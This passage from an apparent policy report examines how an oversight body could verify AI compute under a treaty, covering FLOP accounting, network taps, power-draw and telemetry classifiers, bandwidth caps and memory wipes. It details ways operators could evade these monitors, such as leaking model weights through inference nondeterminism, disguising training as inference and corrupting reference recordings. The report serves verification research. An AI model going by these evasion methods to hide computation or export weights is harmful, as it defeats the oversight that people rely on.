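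The two results differ by less than 4%, which is unusually close. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found an average difference of a factor of 1.4. They recommend that developers report both figures, and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product) and investigate large gaps. Comparing the figures would catch many honest errors but do less against deliberate deception, because the operator supplies the inputs to both formulas and could choose parameter and token counts that match its false utilisation figure.

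Utilisation is the least certain input to the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60% for training language models. Even a narrower range leaves the example undecided:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated total | Compared with the threshold of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.0 × 10^25 | Matches the operator's declaration |
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 | Below |
| 32% | 5.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold |
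| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | Above |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | Above |

The same 43.2 million chip-hours are therefore consistent with either compliance or a serious violation. If this job was the run that the operator declared at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its utilisation was about 13%. That is suspiciously low, but it does not prove that the declaration was false. Training jobs in a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. In a separate comparison of 608 jobs by Pedersen and colleagues, those on 5,888 chips averaged just under 14%. The oversight body could reasonably ask why the operator had tolerated such low utilisation for three months, and would have to consider the answer.

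The EU lets developers use either method if the result is within 30% of the true figure and they keep records of how they reached it, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under the example's rule, the same margin would let an operator whose run took 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP report 5.0 × 10^25 and stay at the limit.

Trustworthy counters would show whether the example run crossed the threshold. In the NVIDIA study, the counters' figures differed from the training software's by less than five percentage points on average at every job size of 768 chips or more. With that margin, a counter reading of 40% would put the example run between 5.4 and 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a range entirely above the threshold.

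Without such counters, the oversight body could try to calculate the highest utilisation that the job could have reached on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. A solution would limit how much computation an operator could hide by claiming that the job ran inefficiently.

### Number formats and different chips

The peak rate in the hardware formula depends on whether the chip stores each number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but halving them typically doubles the operations the chip can do per second. The table compares NVIDIA's H100 with the newer GB200, using specifications and speed ratios from Pedersen and colleagues. The rates are in trillions of operations per second for each GPU.

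| Number format | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit | 1,978 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit | No built-in support | 10,000 |

The example site's assumed rate of 10^15 FLOP per second is close to an H100's 16-bit rate. If the operator had used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the run's total would have been 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 6.2 × 10^25. The tensor-core counter records whether the cores are busy but not which number format they are using, so the oversight body would need a separate record of the format.

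When a run mixes number formats, as many do, the correct peak is an average weighted by the time the chips spend on each format. If half the operations at the example site used 16-bit numbers and half used 8-bit numbers, the chips would spend twice as long on the 16-bit half. The effective peak would be 1.33 × 10^15, not the 1.5 × 10^15 that a simple average gives.

A fleet with several kinds of chip needs a common unit, and the usual choice is the H100-equivalent. A chip's value is its peak rate divided by the H100's peak rate in the same number format. A GB200 GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 10,000 H100s and 4,000 GB200 GPUs make up about 20,000 H100-equivalents. The standard has to name the format, because dividing the GB200's 4-bit rate by the H100's 16-bit rate gives about 10. Peak ratios also overstate the benefit of shorter formats. The GB200's peak rate is four times as high in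 4-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, but in tests 4-bit ran only about 3.4 times as fast.

Developers should state the peak rate they used as well as their result. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the H100's published 16-bit rate, the same inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally, whatever its number format. They argue that two models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well, even if one used twice as many bits. This rule is simple to apply, but techniques that replace most multiplications with simpler steps could be used to lower the count. For BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in a single bit, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the model formula could fall to 0.16. The example run would then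 count as only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. They derive 0.16 by comparing energy use, so it reflects saved electricity more than saved operations and would be a poor basis for a treaty.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the revoked US order as covering "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU threshold counts only floating-point operations. The US wording is safer because a developer could not escape it by switching to integer operations.

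### What counts towards a run

A perfect meter would record everything the chips did, but would not show which operations belong to a particular model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for deciding this and for setting thresholds:

1. Count all the computation and technical costs that a developer spends on a project.
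2. Leave out what others spent on resources that are openly available for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where nobody can obtain exact figures.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for computation and for cost.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly.

Erben and colleagues start from a narrower rule. They count computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. The difference between this rule and the first principle affects most of the disputed cases.

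**Repeated calculation.** To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Doing this throughout a model adds about a third to the arithmetic, so 8 replaces 6 in the model formula and the example run grows from 6 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving recalculation out of the total. Casper and colleagues would count it, along with multiplications by zero, because the hardware performs these operations and they often help. Leaving recalculation out makes models easier to compare, since it does not make a model more capable, but including it makes the total easier to check against chip-hours.

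**Failed runs.** Erben and colleagues exclude abandoned experiments from the count, likening them to general research that also benefits later models. Casper and colleagues object that a developer can train several versions, keep the best and report only that one. Whichever rule a treaty adopts, the operator would have to list its failed runs. Otherwise the oversight body could not account for the chip-hours those runs used, and an operator could hide a successful run by calling it a failure.

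**Fine-tuning.** Developers usually follow the main training run with fine-tuning, a shorter run on specially chosen data. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it through uncounted fine-tuning. They recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original computation, because they find a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% at 14.4%. Counting all fine-tuning would be simpler and would avoid the gap that a fixed percentage leaves. For example, a run of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP with 0.6 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would pass the example threshold in total, but the fine-tuning would not count because it is only 13% of the original.

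A developer can use distillation to train a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", which takes far less computation than reaching the same ability from scratch. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of training the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They would count the teacher's training toward the student's total, while Erben and colleagues would count only the computation the teacher uses to guide the student.

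Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to ten times when they assess a distilled model. A student trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 6 × 10^25. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, so the factor is better suited to choosing which models to examine more closely than to proving a violation.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. Erben and colleagues advise against counting the computation used to produce it if the text could also train other models. They acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model. The Commission's guidelines count this computation, according to PPC Land. Casper and colleagues would count it too, unless the data was already openly available for free. Because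 a developer could publish a half-finished model or dataset and then build on it as a "free" resource, they add that regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months.

**Reinforcement learning.** A model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts can take much more computation than the parameter updates. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. The model formula would miss nearly all of this computation if it covered only the learning. A language model takes about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one. A developer that generates ten answers for each one it trains on therefore uses about 20 operations per parameter on generation for every 6 on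 training. Erben and colleagues count both, because the attempts depend on the model's current state. The hardware method also captures both, but it cannot distinguish these attempts from answers to paying customers, which use the chips in much the same way.

**Combined models.** Some developers build one large model out of several smaller ones. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component in some of these cases. A model built from ten components of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, although the components took 10^26 FLOP in total. Erben and colleagues see no evidence that developers are exploiting this, but advise regulators to reconsider if that changes. A treaty between rivals should probably count the sum of all components from the start.

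Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules do not discourage it. Developers would have to show that the work did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training often improves a model in other ways. Their position seems stronger for an international agreement, because exemptions would require each state to accept its rival's account of why it did the work.

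The example site shows how much depends on these rules. Suppose the job on 20,000 chips was really a whole development project, and both sides agree it took 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The breakdown below is invented, with amounts in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Activity | Amount | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 3.9 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning, including attempts | 0.6 | Count | Count |
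| Fine-tuning to make the model more useful | 0.2 | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning only to refuse dangerous requests | 0.2 | Count | Exclude |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | 0.4 | Exclude | Count |
| Failed runs | 0.9 | Exclude | Count |
| **Total** | **6.2** | **4.9** | **6.0** |

The operator would have to notify the oversight body under the rules of Casper and colleagues but not under the rules of Erben and colleagues. Adding only the synthetic data to the narrower total would raise it to 5.3, and the operator would then have to notify the body under both sets of rules.

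To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. For a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that could leave up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without detailed tracking, which is more than the EU's threshold.

The fifth principle, itemised reporting, makes the counting rule easier to change later. If the operator lists each activity separately, the oversight body can recalculate the total whenever the parties change what counts. It can also compare the sum of all the items with the site's chip-hours. The report should therefore include the activities that the current rule excludes.

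Some computation never appears in a site's own records. An operator that pays to generate training data with another company's model uses chips it does not control, and may be unable to find out how many operations they performed. Casper and colleagues propose a separate cost threshold partly for this reason, since the operator will still have an invoice. The threshold would also cover a developer that pays people to write its data, which is expensive but uses almost no computation.

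## Measurements taken outside the chip

Even a sealed guarantee processor would require both sides to trust the factory that made it, which rival states may find impossible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of methods for checking how a factory made a chip. The survey found no single method that gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter the circuit design, change the chemistry of a few transistors or substitute a different piece of silicon inside the package, and no software update can repair this sabotage. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, therefore proposes that each side treat any processor from abroad as untrusted, even after inspecting it.

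The oversight body can attach its own measuring devices to cables and power supplies outside the chip, while the operator watches everything those devices send out. These devices also work with chips already in use. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. But the operator has to accept a permanent physical presence, because guards, cameras and inspections are needed to confirm that the cables run where the plans show and that the building has no other cables.

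### A network tap, step by step

A *network tap* is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. Cankaya and colleagues put theirs at the boundary of the site, where all its connections to the outside world pass. A hidden training run is of limited use to an operator that can't get the results out, so the design aims to fingerprint everything that leaves or enters. An outgoing message goes through these steps:

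1. A gateway cleans the message. Besides its contents, a network message carries housekeeping fields, and an operator could hide data in any field that nobody checks. The gateway overwrites them. Some fields have to be random for security reasons, so the operator and the oversight body each commit to a random number, reveal it, and combine the two. Neither can steer the result.
2. The gateway holds the message briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between messages could also carry a code.
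3. A processor that the oversight body trusts computes a hash of the contents.
4. The hash, and nothing else, travels to the oversight body along a dedicated fibre. An optical splitter on that fibre divides the light and gives the operator an identical copy. The operator recomputes the hash from the contents, so it would notice if the processor were sending out anything more. Both sides note the time.
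5. The operator stores the contents for as long as the agreement requires, along with the encryption keys if the traffic was encrypted.
6. Weeks or months later, the oversight body picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to open the matching records inside a secure evaluation environment, an isolated facility from which only an agreed answer leaves.
7. Equipment in that facility hashes each record again to confirm that nobody has altered it. It then runs the declared model on the recorded input and checks that the recorded output comes out.

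The oversight body never holds the contents. The two sides have to trust the splitter, a passive piece of glass that both can examine, but they don't have to trust the same processor.

Nobody has built the full gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in ordinary software at about 39 megabits per second, a tiny fraction of the speed of a data-centre link, and expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) cites the German exchange, which has dozens of devices that capture and timestamp traffic from traders' machines. Some traders have reasons to hide what they did, so the equipment already has to produce evidence that stands up in a dispute.

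The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested the hashing step on a link carrying 400 gigabits per second. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that a server with 32 processor cores could keep up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, a realistic size for a data centre. No method could keep up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes, which such a link can carry at a rate of 595 million a second.

The two fastest methods use a secret key, which is a drawback for a treaty because someone who knows the key may be able to find two messages with the same hash. An operator would need the key to recompute every hash, as in step 4. The one ordinary cryptographic hash in the live tests reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets. A programmable chip would probably do better than a server. Cankaya estimates that a mid-range chip costing about $4,000 could compute a standard cryptographic hash at 400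 gigabits per second using less than a quarter of its circuits.

### What taps cost at the boundary and inside

Text takes up very little bandwidth, so the boundary is easy to monitor. Cankaya considers a group of 256 H100-class chips that generates 385,000 tokens per second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes once packaged for sending, so the group sends out less than 0.8 gigabits per second. A site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. At the same rate, the example site's 25,000 chips would send about 75 gigabits per second if they all served customers at once.

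To allow for other traffic, Cankaya also priced taps for 100 times the estimated flow at the larger site. About 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers would cost $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size, cost about $9.3 billion.

| Position of the taps | What they would record | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Everything that enters or leaves | Under 0.01% |
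| Storage network | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save a copy of a model | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Network between the chips | Random samples of the chips' intermediate results | About 0.2–1.5% |

These are estimates of upfront cost, not prices from a working system, and the boundary figure covers materials only. The network between the chips carries far too much data to store, so Cankaya proposes sampling it. The taps would also miss traffic within a rack. In NVIDIA's 72-chip racks the chips communicate over copper, and an optical splitter works only on fibre. To tap copper, the oversight body would need help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects at least a year's delay before production.

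A 20,000-chip job at the example site would spread over about 280 such racks, so taps between racks would capture much of its traffic. Google's design, by contrast, links more than 9,000 of its own chips into a single pod, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending any traffic through a tap placed between pods.

### How many records to check

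Rerunning everything would take as many chips as the site itself, so the scheme depends on random sampling. Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false and the oversight body checks *k* of them at random. The chance that one check misses is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all of them miss is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

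If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks find at least one about 95% of the time.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of records, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. A site with a billion records needs about as many checks as one with a million.

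The chance of finding a hidden run depends heavily on what the oversight body samples. At 40% utilisation, a hidden run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 35 million of the example site's 54 million chip-hours, or 64%. If the oversight body picked three chip-hours at random and had the operator reproduce the work done in each, there would be a 95% chance that at least one belonged to the hidden run.

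Sampling messages at the boundary is much less efficient, because a training run sends almost nothing out until it has finished. A finished model of 500 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte, and the site would send out about 73,000 terabytes over 90 days at 75 gigabits per second. Even if the operator disguised the whole model as customer traffic, only about one record in 73,000 would be false. The oversight body would need roughly 220,000 checks for the same 95% chance of finding one.

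The formula assumes that the operator commits to its records before it learns which ones the oversight body will pick. It also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If 1% of records are false and checks detect only half of those they examine, the chance that 300 checks find at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

Cankaya argues that sampling deters a state that needs to keep its cheating secret, because the oversight body needs to catch it only once. The weak point is that a stray bit flip in a memory chip also produces a mismatch, so a state that cheats can blame its mismatches on hardware faults. If one in 1,000 honestly reported records failed to reproduce, 300 checks would turn up at least one such mismatch about a quarter of the time. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal error rate in advance and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed inquiries that ends by attributing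 each mismatch to a fault or to cheating.

### What can still get past a tap

When a checker recomputes a language model's output, the result can differ from the original at a few tokens, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. The checker has to tolerate these differences, so an operator can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

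This worst case assumes that every chip generates text at full speed and that the operator controls all of the text. On the same assumptions, the example site could leak 5 megabits per second and would need about 19 days, well within the 90-day period. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak. The remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable, and they cite software released in 2026 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that does this with little apparent loss of speed. An agreement could require such software and a log of the settings needed for an exact rerun.

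Smaller leaks are harder to close. An operator could send a signal by choosing when a response breaks off and blaming a hardware fault. At normal failure rates, the example site would have about 12 faults a day, each carrying at most 13 bits. That is too little to export a model but enough to report the answer to a question. The design also places no limit on information hidden in incoming messages, and it relies on guards and sensors to rule out radio transmitters and signals sent along power lines.

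The most important limitation of a boundary tap is that it doesn't stop a hidden computation or show that one is under way. An undeclared job may run for weeks without sending anything across the boundary.

### Reading the power supply

The hidden job would still draw electricity, in a pattern that depends on the kind of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensing coil around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current 10 million times per second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other types of activity. A classifier built from labelled examples distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from those examples. Training stands out mainly because the chip regularly pauses its other work to update the model's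 parameters, which changes the current.

The chip also reports its own power draw, and reading that report would be much cheaper. Gargiulo and Kulp prefer a probe that the auditor owns because an operator can invent the chip's figures or replay old ones from a permitted job. To fool the probe, the operator has to change the work itself. They tested four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises. It caught only 48 to 88% of the training hidden by the fourth, the most effective, until they added a rule to detect the traces that disguise left.

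A real operator might disguise training in a way that nobody has tested. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore checks whether a workload is the declared one rather than whether it is training. The detector learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, much as a bank flags unusual card payments without knowing how each fraud works.

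Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson trained the detector on one set of recordings of this work and used another to set the threshold, the score above which a five-second window counts as unusual. A monitor then checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were unusual.

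The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, whether undisguised or hidden in any of five ways. On the day set aside for testing, Kimpson ran 188 complete episodes, some only five seconds long, in which training alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already sounding when the episode began, so the evidence for prompt detection comes from the other 141. During 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one alarm.

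These results depend on the reference recordings being complete and genuine. When Kimpson left idling out of both the recordings that trained the detector and those that set its alarm threshold, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. This made the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice the problem. Other faults gave no warning. When only the threshold recordings included idling, the threshold rose so far that the monitor never sounded an alarm and missed all 188 episodes.

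An operator could cause the same kind of failure deliberately by training while inspectors make the reference recordings. Eighteen windows of training, totaling a minute and a half, made the detector miss the best-hidden run completely. The usual precaution would be to run known training and check that the detector flags it. That test would have missed the problem, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. Kimpson concludes that test runs must resemble the hidden work inspectors worry about, and that inspectors must control how the reference recordings are made. They should also record on several days, since a detector using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of honest text generation on the other days.

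An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm almost all the time during harmless non-AI jobs that nobody had declared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry but is not in itself a finding of guilt.

At one alarm per 8.8 hours on each of 25,000 chips, the example site would have about 2,800 alarms an hour, or 68,000 a day, and each could prompt an inquiry. But this rate is based on a single alarm, so even if alarms occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,700 to 380,000 a day. The one alarm also came while the chip was idle. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of declared inference and recorded no alarms, but the monitoring was so short that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 per hour. At that rate, a site with every chip serving customers would have 3.8 million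 alarms a day.

The oversight body wouldn't need to investigate every alarm. A run large enough to break the example rule would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when alarms persisted on many connected chips at once. This would work well if false alarms were independent, but not if a software update triggered them across the whole site. Nobody has measured which is more likely, because both studies used one chip at a time.

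A frontier model would also run across many chips, and a commercial site would have far more types of declared work to record. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise after studying the detector, or the disguise that most weakened Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. Measuring power for a whole building would avoid installing 25,000 probes. Kimpson cites related work that detected training hidden within inference this way, but only in simulated data.

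### Limiting the bandwidth between servers

The oversight body could cap the traffic between servers to block large training runs, instead of trying to recognise them. When many servers train one model, they have to keep exchanging updates to it, whereas servers that answer customers can each work alone. The cap could therefore leave inference almost unaffected. At the example site, it would apply to the chips that the operator says it uses only for inference.

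In a project that MIRI supervised, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two servers with two NVIDIA A100 chips each, and reported the results in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation produced the highest inference traffic, peaking at around 700 kilobytes per second. They settled on a limit of 1 megabyte per second.

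Another test used a training method designed to need little communication, in which each server works alone for 500 steps before sharing its results. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the servers still exchanged 150 to 200 megabytes per second whenever they shared results, and the monitor caught them easily.

The cap would be severe for a large model. Sending one full copy of a 500-billion-parameter model at 1 megabyte per second takes 11.6 days, so servers could exchange full copies only seven times in the 90-day period. Compression would speed this up, and better low-communication methods might eventually fit under the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name that possibility as the main threat to the approach. They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. It is therefore debatable how much an inference-only rule would restrain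 AI development.

The right limit depends on the equipment. By their estimate, a rack of 72 newer chips serving a large model would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, so a limit chosen for two small servers would be too low. Loading a model also exceeds the limit, so the rules would have to allow occasional large transfers into a server. An inspector could check the model before each transfer.

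The prototype offers no protection against a dishonest operator, because the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". The prototype also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so a careful operator could send short bursts between readings until the total exceeded a separate hourly limit. Enforcing the cap in separate hardware would be stronger, and Amodo Design has built a prototype that does so with a network processor in each compute tray, the removable unit that holds a few of a rack's chips. Even then, the cap would not restrict training that fits inside one rack.

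### Wiping a rack's memory

Under a bandwidth cap, a rack could still train slowly and store its progress, but regular memory wipes would destroy that progress unless the operator first sent the altered model elsewhere. At 1 megabyte per second, sending a one-terabyte model would take 11.6 days, so a weekly wipe would erase most of the hidden work unless the operator could compress it heavily. After each wipe, the rack would reload only approved software and models.

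It is hard to prove that the operator has erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method that doesn't require trusting the operator's hardware. The oversight body sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough new data to fill its memory. The oversight body then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The machine can reply in time if it has stored the data, but if it kept something else there, it would have to recalculate the missing value, which takes too long because each value depends on so many earlier ones. In Amodo Design's tests, the main processor could compute about 41,000 hashes in a millisecond, so the firm set the minimum for a recalculation at 65,536 hashes.

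The firm first erased a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then timed the method on a server with an H200 and scaled up the results. It estimates that the method would take 43 minutes on one GB200 compute tray without disks. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than 24 hours. A test disk with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full.

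Whether the method is practical depends on how long the wipe takes. A weekly wipe of 43 minutes would use 0.4% of the operator's computing time, while one of 24 hours would use 14%. All the trays in a rack would have to be wiped at the same time, since otherwise the operator could move data from one to another and back. Nobody has tried this on a full rack. Some memory must also be left unwiped, because the wiping program needs somewhere to run. Amodo Design hopes to keep this below one gigabyte, but has not yet found a way to wipe the memory in network switches.

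The simplest way to wipe racks faster may be to keep disks out of them. Amodo Design plans to study data-centre layouts that separate storage from the compute trays. Wiping the racks could then take less than an hour, and taps on the storage network would record what the chips loaded afterwards.

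## What compute records reveal and what they hide

An oversight body has to infer what an operator did from signed chip reports, allocation logs, network taps and power meters, but honest and dishonest operators can produce the same readings. The table covers four questions that a compute treaty would raise. The last one matters if the parties agree to pause training.

| Question | Signal | Likely inference | Innocent explanation |
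|---|---|---|---|
| Was a run above the threshold? | One job holds thousands of chips for weeks | Its total probably exceeds the limit | The chips ran inefficiently, or one label covers several unrelated jobs |
| When did the run start? | A large block of linked chips becomes busy on a certain date | Training began that day | Engineers were testing new hardware or making short trial runs |
| Was the site training or serving users? | Power rises and falls steadily, and servers exchange a lot of data | The chips are training | The site is processing a large batch of stored prompts or running a scientific simulation |
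| Did the mix change after a pause began? | Reported training stops, but the chips stay just as busy | Training continued under another name | Customers took up the spare capacity |

A nightly commitment to the job log fixes the date a job began, but the model's training may have started earlier, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from any of them. A job that began on 1 March may have loaded a model that another site had been training since the autumn. The oversight body cannot tell this from chip-hours, so it also needs a record of the parameters each job started from.

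For the last question, it can compare one record with another. Suppose the example site spends 40% of its chip-hours on training before a pause and reports none afterwards. If those chips now serve customers, the text leaving the site should rise by about two-thirds, from roughly 45 to 75 gigabits per second. If the traffic stays flat, the operator would need to explain why. The reason may be legitimate, since some models write long working notes that users never see, and staff may be running safety tests inside the site. However, a model generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning would leave much the same record.

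### Telling training from other work

In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that cloud companies could probably develop ways to recognise a large training run from data they already held, but listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. Earlier experiments had distinguished machine learning from other computing, but only for users with no reason to disguise their work.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested users who had a reason to hide training. They recorded nine of each chip's own measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their 1,404 runs covered nine NVIDIA GPU models and included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier built from labelled examples identified whether a chip was training with 98.2% accuracy.

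They then spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. To test it on an unfamiliar kind of disguise, they left one family of disguises out of its training examples. It identified 95.2% of the disguises in that family on average, and at least 99.6% when the disguised training was spread over several chips.

In the last round, the evader could study the classifier. One tactic was to run a copy of it and train only while the copy put the chance of training below 30%. Another was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Such tactics evaded the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise of this kind that was in its training data, but only 43 to 87% of those that were not. The hardest disguise to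 detect mixed inference with a light form of training that adjusts only a small add-on to the model.

Rahman and Tajdari call this last round a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the normal case, because rival states would each insist on inspecting the classifier and the evader would therefore receive it as part of the agreement. This seems right for a treaty, which makes 43 to 87% the more relevant result. The reply suggests publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret, which would at least make it harder to train between measurements.

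The classifier also raises false alarms, labelling about 3% of readings from other work as training. If every chip at the example site were serving customers, it would flag about 765 of them at any moment. If 250 chips were secretly training, it would flag about 247 of those and 757 of the others. A run that crossed the threshold within the 90 days would be far easier to see, since at 40% utilisation it would need some 16,000 chips. The false alarms may not be random, because a legitimate service that resembles training could trigger the classifier on every chip it uses, all day.

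All these results assume that the operator cannot forge the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari call for a protected way to read the chip, signed readings, and monitoring software that the operator cannot replace. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looks for signs that remain usable without such protection, such as delays that appear when a chip is already busy. Such signs could show that a chip is in use, but the oversight body wants to know more than that.

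### Reading a whole site's power

Power probes like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used avoid the forgery problem, but a single meter for the whole building would be cheaper and easier to guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how one might work. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in step. This rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down, and the paper's method tracks the drift using a technique from sonar.

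The study had no measurements from a real site, so it tested the method on simulated power data. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of it in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day from one meter.

Only one of the eight disguises often defeated the method. It varied the amount of work in each training step, and its most effective version hid 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the meter still detected 87% of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, but longer monitoring would not have detected most of the rest. In a small experiment on a real chip, the same disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to a given standard, so an operator using it would have about twice as many chip-hours to explain.

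The meter detects a rhythm, but training isn't the only possible source. Servers working through a large batch of stored prompts may also produce one, and so may a group of servers that only reads prompts while other servers generate the answers. The circuits that regulate a chip's power can add their own rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each site's known rhythms, but point out that an operator that knew the list could adjust its training to match a rhythm on it.

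Power is a much weaker guide to the amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work an operator could do without drawing a suspicious amount of energy. An operation's energy cost depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. Inspectors who see only the total have to allow for the most expensive way of doing the declared work. A cheat does that work in the cheapest way and spends the difference:

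hidden operations ≤ (energy saved on declared work + energy saved on overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the machine time the declared work leaves free, so the true limit is the smaller of the two. The table applies their measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips to the example site, whose newer chips would give somewhat different figures.

| What inspectors have | Hidden work they cannot rule out, as a share of the site's capacity | At the example site (FLOP) |
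|---|---|---|
| Power readings only, worst case | 116% | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Power readings only, against a schedule designed to match the expected energy | At least 41% | 8.0 × 10^25 |
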